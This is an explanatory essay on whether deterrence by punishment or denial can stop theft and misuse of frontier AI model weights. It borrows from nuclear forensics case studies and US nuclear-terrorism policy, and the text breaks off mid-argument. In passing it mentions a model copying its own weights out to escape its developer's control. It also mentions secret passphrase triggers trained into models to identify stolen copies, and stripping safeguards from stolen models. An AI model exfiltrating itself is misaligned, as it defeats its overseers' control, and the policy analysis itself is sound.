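# Can Deterrence Work When Frontier Model Weights Can Be Stolen?

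## What does it mean to deter someone from stealing or using an AI model?

Deterrence means discouraging an act in advance, usually by threatening whoever might commit it. Most of the theory dates from the first two decades of the Cold War, when strategists asked how a state could prevent a nuclear attack that it had no physical means of stopping. Governments have since applied the same ideas to terrorism and cyberattacks. Threats are weaker against cyberattacks because the victim often cannot tell whom to punish. Model theft adds to this problem because an attacker can use a model stolen from its developer, so investigators may correctly identify the model and still blame the wrong party.

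### What a thief gets

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Engineers write the program that runs the model, but training sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly on thousands of specialised chips until the model answers well. Anyone who has the file can run the model and can also alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Exfiltration is the security term for copying data, such as these weights, out of a protected system without permission.

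Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Theft matters mainly for these closed models, especially frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

A copy of a model's weights gives a thief so much because nearly all the expense of a model comes before the file exists. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, argues that a rival who has the weights needs none of the computing power, training data or algorithmic improvements required to reproduce a frontier model. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (the word fragments that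 models read and write, about four to every three words). At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These models are long out of date, but the figures illustrate how much more it costs to train a model than to run it.

A thief who has the weights still needs chips, because a frontier model does not run on a laptop. The thief also needs the architecture, which determines how the weights fit together. RAND regards the architecture as harder to protect than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it and a thief might work it out from the weights file anyway. Finally, the thief needs people skilled enough to get the model running and, if the aim is misuse, to remove its safeguards.

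Stolen weights are worth less to a thief who lacks chips and research knowledge. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hurried essay, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen OpenAI model, because it lacks the chips and scale to compete on price. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. And if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, a stolen model gives the thief only a short lead. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research itself, and in removing a model's safeguards for uses such as mass surveillance or weapons development.

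A thief who fears punishment also has to keep the model secret, which rules out some of the more obvious ways of profiting from it. If a state published what it stole or sold access to it, the developer might recognise the model. Banerjee suggests that the developer could train the model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspected copy.

Few leaks or thefts of leading AI models are publicly known. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. These counts are consistent if a leak by someone with permitted access does not count as theft.

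A more recent case comes closer to the theft of frontier model weights. In early October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, and reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The intruders did get to weights, although unfinished customer models are a long way from a frontier developer's best system.

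### Two acts, four parties

"Deterring model theft" can mean deterring the theft itself or deterring harmful use of the stolen copy, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or help with a weapon. The two acts may happen months apart, and different people may commit them. A threat that deters one can fail to deter the other. For example, a government might fail to persuade a foreign intelligence service not to steal a model, but still persuade it never to use the model against the government's power grid.

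Four parties might find themselves on the receiving end of a threat.

The most obvious party to deter is the thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists possible thieves ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. Banerjee adds activists who want to publish the model on principle, and the odd case in which the model copies itself out to escape its developer's control. It is not obvious how the threat of punishment would deter the model in that last case.

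The user is whoever does harm with the stolen copy. The thief can be the user, but can also sell the weights or post them online, after which the user could be nearly anyone.

A court or regulator could punish a developer whose model was stolen for choosing to guard the weights poorly, even though the developer did not choose the attack.

The state that hosts the developer is less directly involved, but it can set security rules for companies on its territory. A victim abroad might hold it to account for failing to do so.

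The idea of threatening the developer and its government, even though neither wanted the attack, comes from work on nuclear terrorism. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, argues that nobody can deter groups such as Al Qaeda from seeking a bomb, but that they could get one only from a state, and states do respond to threats. This holds whether the state would hand over the weapon or merely fail to prevent its theft. The AI version would pressure the developer and its government because the thief is out of reach.

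### Punishment and denial

Litwak uses the political scientist Glenn Snyder's distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Punishment works on the attacker's intentions by threatening consequences after the act. Denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, either by keeping the means out of the attacker's hands or by defences that make those means ineffective. For AI models, punishment includes indictments, sanctions and retaliation, while denial includes locking down servers and hardening the hospital or power grid that a stolen model might be used against. RAND's five security levels, which range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states, are levels of denial.

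Both kinds fit into one condition. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits holds back when

s × B < K + q × C

where

- s is the chance that the attempt succeeds;
- B is what the attacker gains if it does;
- K is the cost of trying, which the attacker pays either way;
- C is the penalty;
- q is the chance that the penalty actually arrives.

Denial lowers the chance that a theft succeeds (s) and raises the resources it takes to attempt one (K). Punishment works through the expected penalty, which is the chance of being punished (q) times the severity of the punishment (C). Good security can support both, since the monitoring that blocks a break-in also helps the owner notice one, which makes punishment more likely.

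These are all the attacker's own estimates, so a capability the attacker has never heard of can't deter them. For this reason, Litwak thinks the United States should publicise its ability to trace nuclear material.

The term that does most of the work here is q, which is itself a product of three chances: that the victim notices the act, that the victim then names the right actor, and that a penalty then follows. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, breaks down the certainty of criminal punishment in the same way, into a chance of arrest, a chance of conviction given arrest, and so on down the line. Chains like this shrink quickly. Suppose the victim has a 0.5 chance of noticing, a 0.5 chance of naming the culprit once it has noticed, and a 0.3 chance of following through. Then

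q = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075

and, leaving K out, the penalty must exceed about 13 times the attacker's expected gain (1 divided by 0.075). Banerjee imagines that a state might pay $100 million or more for stolen frontier weights. For a thief certain of success and of a $100 million sale, the penalty would have to be worth more than $1.3 billion. The three chances are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for weight theft.

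Better forensics cannot make up for a government that is unwilling to act on the findings. With the same numbers, raising the chance of follow-through from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts q to 0.1, while raising the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts it only to 0.09. Even if the victim noticed every theft and always named the right thief, q would be no more than 0.3, so the penalty would have to be over three times the expected gain to deter the theft.

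### Where the simple condition goes wrong

In the formula, doubling q has the same effect as doubling C, but studies of ordinary crime suggest otherwise. Nagin reads the evidence as showing that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little or nothing. One study Nagin reviews found that young American men's estimates of their risk of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points once they reached the age at which adult courts took over, but it found no convincing change in their behavior. In another, an experiment on unpaid court fines, the imminent prospect of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

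It is unclear how far this applies to an intelligence service. Nagin attributes much of the harm of being arrested to lost standing among friends, family and employers, and an officer who steals on government orders probably risks little of that. But the finding is evidence against the idea that a government can offset a tiny q by announcing an enormous C.

A second problem is that defenders make mistakes. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use a mathematical model of one defender and several possible attackers to distinguish three errors: missing a real attack, seeing an attack that never happened, and blaming the wrong party. Their example of the last is Solar Sunrise, a 1998 investigation into break-ins at US military networks. The Department of Defense first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed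 to originate, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Blaming the wrong party weakens deterrence more than the simple condition implies. It lowers q for the guilty, and it also means that innocent parties are sometimes punished. An actor who expects a penalty even after behaving well has less reason to behave well, so deterrence depends on the difference between a guilty actor's chance of punishment and an innocent one's. If those chances are 7.5 per cent and 2.5 per cent, the difference is 5 percentage points, and the penalty needed rises from about 13 times the expected gain to 20 times.

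One attacker's q also depends on what the others do. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others, who then have more reason to attack. Baliga and colleagues, whose model shows this effect, give the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony through internet addresses in North Korea, which was already a prime suspect for almost any attack. A country with a reputation for stealing technology would give the same cover to anyone else who stole model weights.

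### Why theft is an awkward act to deter

Copying a model's weights leaves the owner's file unchanged and the model still serving customers, so an inventory can't reveal the theft as it can with stolen uranium. The only traces are those of the copying, such as unusual traffic or an unexplained login. RAND sees some help in the size of the files, because several terabytes are harder to move unobserved, but this helps only if someone is monitoring the connection the thief uses.

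The Fireworks case shows how late discovery can come, even during an investigation. 杨 (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that the company's first notice, on 9 October, described access to internal secrets but no sign that model data had got out. The company did not mention unfinished weights until an update on 9 November. Evidence linked the October break-in to a criminal group that, by this account, resold access to AI models. A quieter intruder who wanted only the weights might have gone unnoticed for longer.

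Even a victim that notices a theft may not retaliate. In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from US military networks in a breach later known as Titan Rain. The United States knew about the loss but did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* puts this down to the difficulty of attribution, or establishing who was responsible.

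Harmful use is different because the victim of a destructive attack will usually know about it. The difficulty is identifying the attacker. William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, observed in 2010 that missiles carry a return address and computer viruses mostly do not. A stolen model may lead investigators to the wrong party. If they prove that a particular closed model ran an attack, they have identified its developer, who may have had nothing to do with it. The person giving the instructions could be a paying customer, the thief, a buyer two sales removed from the thief or, if someone posted the weights online, a person with no connection to any of them. Each step in tracing the attack to that person has its own probability of success, which must be multiplied into q.

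The path makes the developer and its home state the easiest parties to find, and so the easiest to threaten. Litwak warns that, in the nuclear case, relying too heavily on punishment can weaken a state's incentive to cooperate on securing its material. Similarly, a developer that expects heavy penalties for losing its weights has a motive to hide a theft, and it is often the only party able to notice one. Raising C for the developer could therefore lower q for the thief.

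Deterrence also has to work before a thief posts the weights, because the thief cannot take them back afterward, whatever the penalty. Punishment may still discourage the next thief, but everyone who downloaded the file keeps a working model, and a government that wants to restrain them has to deal with each one separately.

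## How do investigators trace nuclear material to its source?

The chance of naming the right culprit is one of the factors in q, and governments have spent about three decades trying to raise it for nuclear material. Their main tool is nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material, devices or debris to learn where they came from and what has happened to them since. *Nuclear Forensics as Nuclear Material Analysis for Security Purposes* (Fedchenko, 2017) traces the methods to Cold War monitoring of foreign weapons tests. The field dates from the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union fell apart and people with access to uranium and plutonium began trying to sell them.

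Chemists can determine what a powder is and how it was made, but usually not who carried it. Kristo's *U.S. and Russian Collaboration in the Area of Nuclear Forensics* therefore treats forensics as only one input to attribution, alongside police work and intelligence.

Investigators sometimes obtain the material before anyone uses it. Because it is still intact, they can weigh it, photograph its grains, work out its age and lift fingerprints from the container.

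A nuclear explosion destroys most of this evidence. It vaporises the packaging, and no pellet or grain keeps its shape. Fission uses up part of the original uranium or plutonium and creates new isotopes, while the fireball mixes the remains with soil and concrete that contain their own uranium and thorium. Analysts have to infer what went into the bomb from the debris, although they can also learn something about the bomb's design from it. Collecting the debris is also difficult. The US National Academies' *Assessing U.S. Nuclear Forensics*, the main chapter of a 2021 review that Congress ordered, explains that ground teams use models of the fallout plume to choose where to sample. The models are least reliable soon after the explosion, and a poor sample hampers every later step.

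Nobody has yet had to trace a terrorist's nuclear bomb from its debris. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) reports that the United States has proven its forensic capability in real seizures of nuclear material, but has tested it for a nuclear explosion only in exercises.

### Clues in seized material

Analysts use the word "signature" for any feature that helps link a sample to a place or process. The most important is the mix of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2015 review by Keegan, Kristo and colleagues, explains what the mix can show. Natural uranium contains 0.72 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers want, and uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. Reactors produce uranium-236, so its presence in fresh material means that somebody has recycled used fuel. The mix can also rule a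 source out. When Australian police found two uranium powders in an illegal amphetamine laboratory, both contained less uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Only an enrichment plant can lower the uranium-235 content, and Australia has none, so the powders came from abroad.

Impurities are most useful for tracing uranium that has had little processing, because each refining step removes some of them. In 2009 Australian police raided another drug laboratory and found a jar of ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from uranium ore. The powder's strontium, lead and pattern of rare earth elements matched Mary Kathleen, a closed Australian mine.

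The physical form of reactor fuel can reveal its source, because each type of reactor takes pellets of particular dimensions. In 2003 a European laboratory in Karlsruhe received four pellets from Lithuania, each with a central hole and one concave end. Their size and enrichment matched a Soviet-designed reactor, the RBMK-1500, and the only unit of that type still running was at Ignalina in Lithuania. Analysts dated the pellets to the end of 1990, which was consistent with other intelligence that they came from a fuel assembly stolen from Ignalina in 1992. Such a precise match is rare. Fedchenko describes 72 pellets seized by German police in Augsburg in 1992, which the same laboratory could trace only to two possible makers, a plant in Russia and one in Kazakhstan.

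Investigators use ordinary police evidence, such as packaging. The concentrate from Mary Kathleen was in a Vegemite jar made between 1956 and 1991, which was consistent with an Australian origin.

The clues can conflict. The Mary Kathleen powder gave a production date of January 1964, but the analysts trusted its impurities more, and those pointed to a later period when the mill used a different chemical. Its grains also looked different under the microscope from the mine's reference sample. Hutcheon, Kristo and Knight (2015) explain in *Nonproliferation Nuclear Forensics* that each signature is consistent with a set of possible sources. With enough independent signatures, ideally only one source belongs to every set, but they note that this seldom happens in practice.

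### Working out a sample's age

Radioactive decay provides a clock. All uranium contains a little uranium-234, which slowly turns into thorium-230. A plant that purifies uranium removes the thorium, and new thorium then builds up at a known rate. Over a few years, to a very good approximation,

thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms = λ × t

where

- λ is the fraction of the uranium-234 that decays each year;
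- t is the number of years since purification.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the weapons laboratory where Kristo works, puts the half-life of uranium-234 at 245,000 years, so its decay constant λ is about 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Thorium-230 also decays, but its half-life of 75,700 years makes the loss negligible here.

Take a powder that a plant last purified at the end of October 1993 and that customs officers seized at the end of May 1999, 5.58 years later. The ratio on the day of the seizure is

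2.83 × 10⁻⁶ × 5.58 = 1.58 × 10⁻⁵

or about 16 thorium atoms for every million atoms of uranium-234. Analysts do the sum in reverse, measuring the ratio and dividing by λ to get the age.

This example is based on a real 4-gram powder sample in which uranium-234 made up only 1.2 per cent of the uranium. The sample therefore contained roughly one thorium atom for every five million uranium atoms, or less than a microgram of thorium in total. To date it to within 50 days, the laboratory had to measure the ratio to within about 2.5 per cent.

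Thorium dating assumes that purification removed all the thorium. If one thorium atom remained per million atoms of uranium-234, the sample would look four months too old. Keegan and colleagues describe an exercise in which several laboratories tested the same pieces of highly enriched uranium metal. Thorium dating gave May 2003, when a plant had cast the metal, but protactinium dating gave 1976. Thorium had floated to the top of the molten metal and separated from it, while some of the protactinium had stayed behind. Age dating works well for enriched, highly purified uranium, but a European Commission study, *On the Use and Limitations of Age Dating in Nuclear Safeguards*, found severe discrepancies for natural uranium.

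Its great advantage is that it depends only on physics. Hutcheon and colleagues call such a signature predictive, unlike a comparative signature, which analysts can interpret only by checking it against a known sample.

### Ruse, Paris and Chisinau

The best-known test of these methods involves three seizures over twelve years. *Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination* (Smith, 2021) reports the laboratory results, and the Center for Public Integrity, a US news organisation, investigated the smuggling in 2015.

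On 29 May 1999, Bulgarian customs officers at Ruse, on the Danube border with Romania, stopped a man driving from Istanbul towards Moldova. He was nervous, and he had almost no luggage and a suspiciously clean car. The officers searched him and found a document that mentioned uranium-235, then a lead cylinder hidden inside an air compressor. The cylinder held a sealed glass ampoule, cushioned by yellow wax, with 4 grams of fine black powder inside. The driver told police that he had bought it in Moldova and failed to sell it in Turkey. Bulgarian scientists identified the powder as highly enriched uranium, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory received the sample for full analysis in February 2000.

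In July 2001, French security services heard that a known con man was offering 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Paris. Officers with radiation detectors found nothing in his apartment or garage but got a reading from his van. The van held another lead cylinder with yellow wax and a glass ampoule, this time containing about half a gram of powder.

The third ampoule surfaced in June 2011 in Chisinau, the Moldovan capital. The buyer was working with the police and had put more than $330,000 in a bank as a first payment. The sellers had promised kilograms more, and plutonium too if the buyers proved serious. The official who first examined the ampoule expected a hoax and handled it without gloves. FBI agents flew the material to Livermore, while the Karlsruhe laboratory worked from traces on a swipe. Dating so little material required a new method, which Varga, Wallenius and colleagues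 describe in *Measurement of production date (age) of nanogram amount of uranium* (2019).

| | Ruse, 1999 | Paris, 2001 | Chisinau, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount seized | 4 g | about 0.5 g | 4.4 g |
| Uranium-235 | 72.7% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Last purified | Oct/Nov 1993 (± 50 days) | Nov 1994 (± 100 days) | Dec 1992 (± 1 year) |

Keegan and colleagues consider the uranium-236 share the key measurement because such a high share is very unusual. It means that the fuel was heavily burned in a reactor before it was recycled. The Ruse and Paris powders also contained similar traces of plutonium, two to three parts per billion. Their packaging matched too, including the barium chromate used to colour the wax, an additive uncommon in North America.

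The Ruse and Paris samples were purified a year apart, which is more than measurement error can explain, so the powders came from different batches. The Chisinau sample's date is uncertain enough to match the Ruse batch but not the Paris one. Whoever supplied the ampoules apparently had access to uranium from at least two production runs.

### From a match to a plant

US officials told the Center that they believe all three samples came from the Mayak Production Association, a closed nuclear site in the Urals that made the fuel for Russia's first nuclear warheads. Livermore has a classified library of foreign nuclear particles for comparison with samples like these. Smith is more cautious, saying that the evidence on the exact source is inconclusive and rules out only a North American origin. The published results are strong evidence that the samples share an origin and good evidence that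 they came from a plant in the former Soviet Union. Tracing them to Mayak depends on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

Accounts also differ on how much uranium is missing. According to the Center, US intelligence agencies have concluded that thieves took enough for a bomb and have been offering samples of it ever since. The sellers always claimed to have kilograms, but the three seizures totaled less than 9 grams. Livermore's Patrick Grant and colleagues noted that the Ruse ampoule resembled those Russian plants use for samples of particular production runs. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, could imagine a thief sweeping a roomful of such samples into a suitcase. That would explain the different batches and mean the kilograms may never have existed.

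Between 2004 and 2006, the Bochvar Institute in Moscow analysed 0.59 grams of the Ruse powder under a contract with Livermore. Kristo reports that its scientists confirmed all the American measurements and found an aluminium-bearing component that the US laboratories had missed. They agreed that the powder was recycled, heavily used reactor fuel, probably meant to become fuel for a research reactor. But they disagreed with the Americans about what the data proved, holding that any nuclear state with the right facilities could have made the powder.

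Russian officials said less about the later seizures. A former senior Obama administration official told the Center that Russia never told Washington whether it had investigated the Chisinau case. Kirill Komarov of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, dismissed the idea of a stolen cache as "a question out of spy plots".

Only sellers and couriers ended up in court. Bulgaria had no law against possessing or transporting nuclear material in 1999, so its judges could convict the Ruse driver only of customs offences, and they released him for time served. France put its smugglers on trial in 2003. In Moldova one intermediary received a five-year sentence and another served three years. The former policeman who delivered the uranium fled to Transnistria, a breakaway region with Russian troops, after a court released him to await trial. The alleged leader, a retired Russian officer, reportedly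 went to Russia, and Moldovan police got no answer when they requested information about him.

By 2015 prosecutors in the three countries had charged seven people, all of whom officials considered minor figures, but had not publicly identified whoever took the uranium from its plant. For that person q was zero, even though the chemical analysis had worked about as well as it can.

### Speed, staff and reference data

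The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have reviewed the American nuclear forensics programme twice. Their 2010 committee, under the National Research Council name, listed questions a president would want answered after a seizure, such as where the material came from, who had it and whether there is more. It found that the country had substantial capabilities but not yet an operational programme. Nuclear forensics relied on staff and leftover money from other work, mostly on weapons, and some agencies did not share their databases. One official told the committee that everyone wanted to use the capabilities but nobody wanted to pay to maintain them.

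The second review, the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), found that nuclear forensics improved substantially until the end of 2016. After that, two of the agencies that paid for the work reduced their support as the Trump administration shifted its attention from terrorism to rivalry with Russia and China.

The committee credited the Air Force centre that handles debris and its partner laboratories with finding steps they could carry out at the same time, but it still wanted faster and more certain answers. International guidelines for seized material, which Hutcheon and colleagues reproduce, divide the tests into those completed within 24 hours, a week and two months. A government under pressure to retaliate may not wait that long. The committee also met only a few people who could describe how the parts of a working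 national capability should fit together.

Staffing depended on a small supply of specialists. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Predetonation Nuclear Forensics* describes Livermore as one of only two US laboratories designated to analyse seized bomb-grade material in bulk. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security stopped recruiting for a graduate fellowship in the field because it believed it had met its target and because one graduate had not found a job. The committee thought this reasoning was poor because experienced staff keep retiring.

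Reference data remained a weakness. Officials assured the committee several times that "the walls would come down" between classified databases in an emergency, but the committee called it a mistake to count on this without rehearsing it. Samples from old nuclear tests were still waiting for analysis, and the committee proposed a new programme to collect and study foreign nuclear materials. It considered a complete world collection impossible and also unnecessary, because a better understanding of how plants make their material would let analysts predict the properties of materials they had never sampled.

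The committee believed that a visible forensic capability deters attacks, but conceded that nobody can measure the effect because there is no way to know which attacks it prevented.

### What tracing depends on

Investigators can trace nuclear material when it has a signature that is hard to change, they have a reference library to compare it with, and there are few possible sources.

A smuggler can throw away a lead cylinder, but changing the uranium's mix of isotopes takes a reactor, an enrichment plant or a stock of different uranium to blend in, and blending in a lower grade reduces the enrichment the buyer is paying for. Age is easier to tamper with, because anyone able to purify uranium can reset its measured age, but purification does not remove the uranium-236. Kristo also describes how a plant could deliberately mark reactor fuel by adding small amounts of chosen elements, with isotope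 ratios that encode where the fuel came from. Owners of AI models can likewise rely on natural marks or plant their own.

Analysts needed no library to link the Ruse and Paris powders, because they could compare the two directly. To name a plant as the source, they needed samples or records from that plant. The suspected state controls those, and it has the most reason to withhold them because it has the most to lose from a match. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report by the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, noted that much of the necessary data was held abroad. Russia treats the isotopic composition of its highly enriched uranium as a state secret, while the United States does not.

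The list of possible sources is short because making bomb material takes large, conspicuous plants. The Center counted roughly two dozen countries with enough of it for a weapon, and fewer can recycle reactor fuel. Even so, Kristo expects that it will always be difficult to distinguish sites with similar production histories, a difficulty the Bochvar scientists exploited. Tracing material to a single site also doesn't identify the thief. Investigators traced the Ignalina pellets to a power station, but somebody still had to find out who stole them.

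## Whom did governments threaten to punish if stolen nuclear material was used?

If investigators matched a bomb's debris to a particular plant, a government would know who had owned the material, but not necessarily how the bombers got it. The owner might have sold it or given it away, which strategists call transfer, or thieves might have taken it, which they call leakage. Since 2006 the United States has threatened states that help terrorists get a bomb, but the wording leaves unclear whether the threat covers a state whose material was stolen.

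### From North Korea to "any state"

In June 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush declared deterrence meaningless against terrorist networks with no country to defend. The fear that Saddam Hussein might one day arm terrorists helped drive the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The physicist Michael Levi (2004) had more faith in deterrence. In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, he argued that a dictator could arm terrorists safely only if nobody could trace the bomb, so the ability to trace it would restore much of the old deterrent.

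*U.S. Issues Broad Threat to WMD Accomplices*, Boese's 2008 article for *Arms Control Today*, reports that US officials met in May 2006 to consider warning other countries that they would be "fully responsible" if terrorists used their nuclear weapons or material on US soil. The meeting reportedly ended without a decision. After North Korea tested a nuclear device that October, Bush declared that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to other states or to non-state groups. The May proposal would have covered stolen material, because it depended only on whose material the terrorists used, while Bush's warning covered only transfers.

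Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, extended the warning in February 2008. He said the United States would hold "fully accountable" any state or non-state group "supporting or enabling" terrorists who sought or used weapons of mass destruction, which include chemical and biological weapons. The United States could therefore hold a state accountable even if no attack took place.

Whether "enabling" covers poor security is debatable. In a later report, *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008), Levi thought Hadley's statement allowed for retaliation over accidental losses. But Hadley's examples were facilitating, financing, and providing expertise or safe haven, which are mostly deliberate. Joe Biden, then a senator, had been clearer in 2007, when he proposed to hold accountable any country "willfully neglecting" its duty to secure its nuclear weapons and material.

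The Obama administration repeated Hadley's wording in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy. The Trump administration kept "fully accountable" in its 2018 review but applied it only to nuclear devices. The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* describes the 2018 version as perhaps the most aggressive, because the administration also warned that after a terrorist nuclear attack the United States could consider "the ultimate form of retaliation". The White House's *National Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Terrorism* (2018) made deterring support for such terrorism one of its eight lines of effort.

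The Biden administration softened the language. Its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* drops "fully" and describes forensics as the scientific basis for holding states accountable. The passage covers transfer by hostile states, which might provide terrorists with material or other assistance, and does not threaten states that have lost material to thieves. A 2023 White House fact sheet, *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction*, promises to hold accountable those who give "material, financial, or other support" to non-state groups seeking such weapons, which also sounds like deliberate help.

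No formal posture review has replaced Biden's. The Pentagon chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). That review was still under way at the start of October, according to the International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026).

In 2006, French President Jacques Chirac also warned leaders of states that use terrorist methods against France that they would face a response, which could be conventional or "of a different kind" (quoted in Leah 2013, *Article Review 25*). He too was addressing leaders who act deliberately.

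### Why the threat stayed vague

No administration has explained what "fully accountable" would mean. In June 2008, Boese's magazine asked the State Department whether the "overwhelming force" in Hadley's speech could include nuclear weapons. The department declined to answer but listed diplomacy, the seizure of funds, military action and overwhelming force as possible responses.

Litwak calls this calculated ambiguity, because it threatens retaliation without committing a president to any particular kind. One reason for the ambiguity is that a single sentence had to cover very different culprits. The United States could conceivably attack North Korea, but hardly Russia. Jean du Preez, a former South African arms control negotiator, asked Boese what would happen if an al Qaeda cell in Italy or South Africa was behind an attack. A former US security official had earlier told *Defense News*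 that "a declaratory policy you can't carry out is the worst thing imaginable".

The United States had also promised in 1978, 1995 and 2002 not to use nuclear weapons against most countries that lacked them. Because Hadley had not mentioned a nuclear response, the State Department could say that the promise still stood. Du Preez thought Hadley had broken it anyway.

An ambiguous threat leaves its target unsure how large the penalty will be and whether any penalty will follow. The first evidence suggested that one might not. Months after Bush's warning, US officials learned that North Korea had helped Syria build a nuclear reactor. The Bush administration cited doubts about the intelligence and took no military action, and Israel bombed the site instead. The case was only a partial test of the warning, because it involved a reactor rather than a bomb and no terrorists took part.

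Levi had foreseen the difficulty in 2004. Few people would doubt that the United States would retaliate after a nuclear explosion in one of its cities. But North Korea had more than 10,000 artillery pieces within reach of Seoul, so it might gamble that Washington would not punish a transfer it had intercepted. Levi therefore wanted the United States to threaten retaliation for an attack rather than for a transfer.

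### Does a state answer for stolen material?

Levi's 2004 article treats separately whether retaliation is morally acceptable and whether it is wise. Levi argues that the morality of retaliation does not depend on whether the state gave the material away or lost it, because a state that chooses to build nuclear weapons accepts responsibility for controlling them. Levi compares this with the Cold War, when neither side distinguished much in its threats between deliberate and accidental missile launches.

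Whether retaliation is wise depends on the country. Levi thought in 2004 that the United States had little to lose by retaliating against North Korea or Iran, since doing so would probably remove both the regime and the nuclear threat. Retaliating against Russia would do little to stop further thefts, might provoke a nuclear response, and would punish a country that almost certainly had not intended the attack. Pakistan was the hardest case because it was an ally against terrorism but had sold nuclear equipment abroad. Levi advised Washington to decide its policy in advance, privately tell Pakistan's leaders if it meant to hold them responsible, and offer to help secure their arsenal.

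A "negligence doctrine" would go further and threaten retaliation against a state that fails to secure material that terrorists then use. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror*, a viewpoint written around 2005 for the *Nonproliferation Review*, proposes this approach. The terrorists themselves are out of reach, so the doctrine targets the nearest cause that a government can punish. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated a 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, also supported extending deterrence to negligent states.

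The article borrows from the American law of negligent entrustment, under which a person who gives a gun or a car to someone plainly unfit to have it is liable for the harm that follows. The comparison fits a state that recklessly supplies terrorists better than one that is robbed because its security is weak, since the robbed state did not hand anything over. To cover theft, the doctrine needs a standard of reasonable security, so that a government can tell whether the robbed state was careless or unlucky.

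In the foreword to Decker (2011), *Before the First Bomb Goes Off*, Graham Allison of Harvard suggests judging states by how well they secured their nuclear material. States that met a "gold standard" of security and let outsiders verify it would carry less blame if their material was stolen anyway. States that refused would go on the list of suspects. States that knowingly let terrorists obtain material would face consequences ranging from financial reparations to military retaliation.

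The gold standard gives owners a reason to improve security and open their sites before material goes missing, but it offers much less to an owner that fell short and has just discovered a theft. Decker asks why a state that expects punishment would help investigators trace its own material, and looks for answers in other fields where wrongdoers still cooperate.

### What a threat does to an owner's cooperation

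Most work against nuclear terrorism is deterrence by denial, and much of it depends on owners letting foreign experts help them guard their material. Fear of punishment may make an owner guard its material better, but it may also make the owner keep those experts out. Litwak regards this as a tension that governments can manage but not resolve.

By 2008 Levi had come to believe that the United States should rule out retaliating against any careless owner except North Korea. One reason was that the threat would add little. Russia and Pakistan had terrorists of their own, so the possibility of a bomb in Moscow or Islamabad already gave them a stronger motive to secure their material than anything Washington might do. An American military attack on Russia was implausible, and economic or political penalties would be weaker threats. Georgia and Kazakhstan had vulnerable material and less to fear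 from terrorists, but they were already cooperating.

The threat would also discourage owners from cooperating with other governments. Foreign experts who visit a site to improve its locks may learn what its uranium looks like, and their government could use that knowledge to identify the owner after an attack. An owner that fears retaliation more has more reason to refuse the visit. Levi also feared that an owner would hide a theft when other governments most needed to know about it, and would refuse to help find any remaining bombs after an attack.

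Some simple arithmetic shows when hiding a theft would pay. Suppose that thieves have taken enough material for a bomb and that the owner has found out. Let

- u be the chance that they explode it if the owner keeps quiet;
- v be the smaller chance that they explode it if the owner raises the alarm;
- a be the chance that investigators trace the bomb to an owner that kept quiet;
- P be the penalty for the owner.

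An owner that raises the alarm has identified itself, so its expected penalty is v × P. If it keeps quiet, its expected penalty is u × a × P. An owner that cares only about the penalty therefore keeps quiet when

a < v ÷ u

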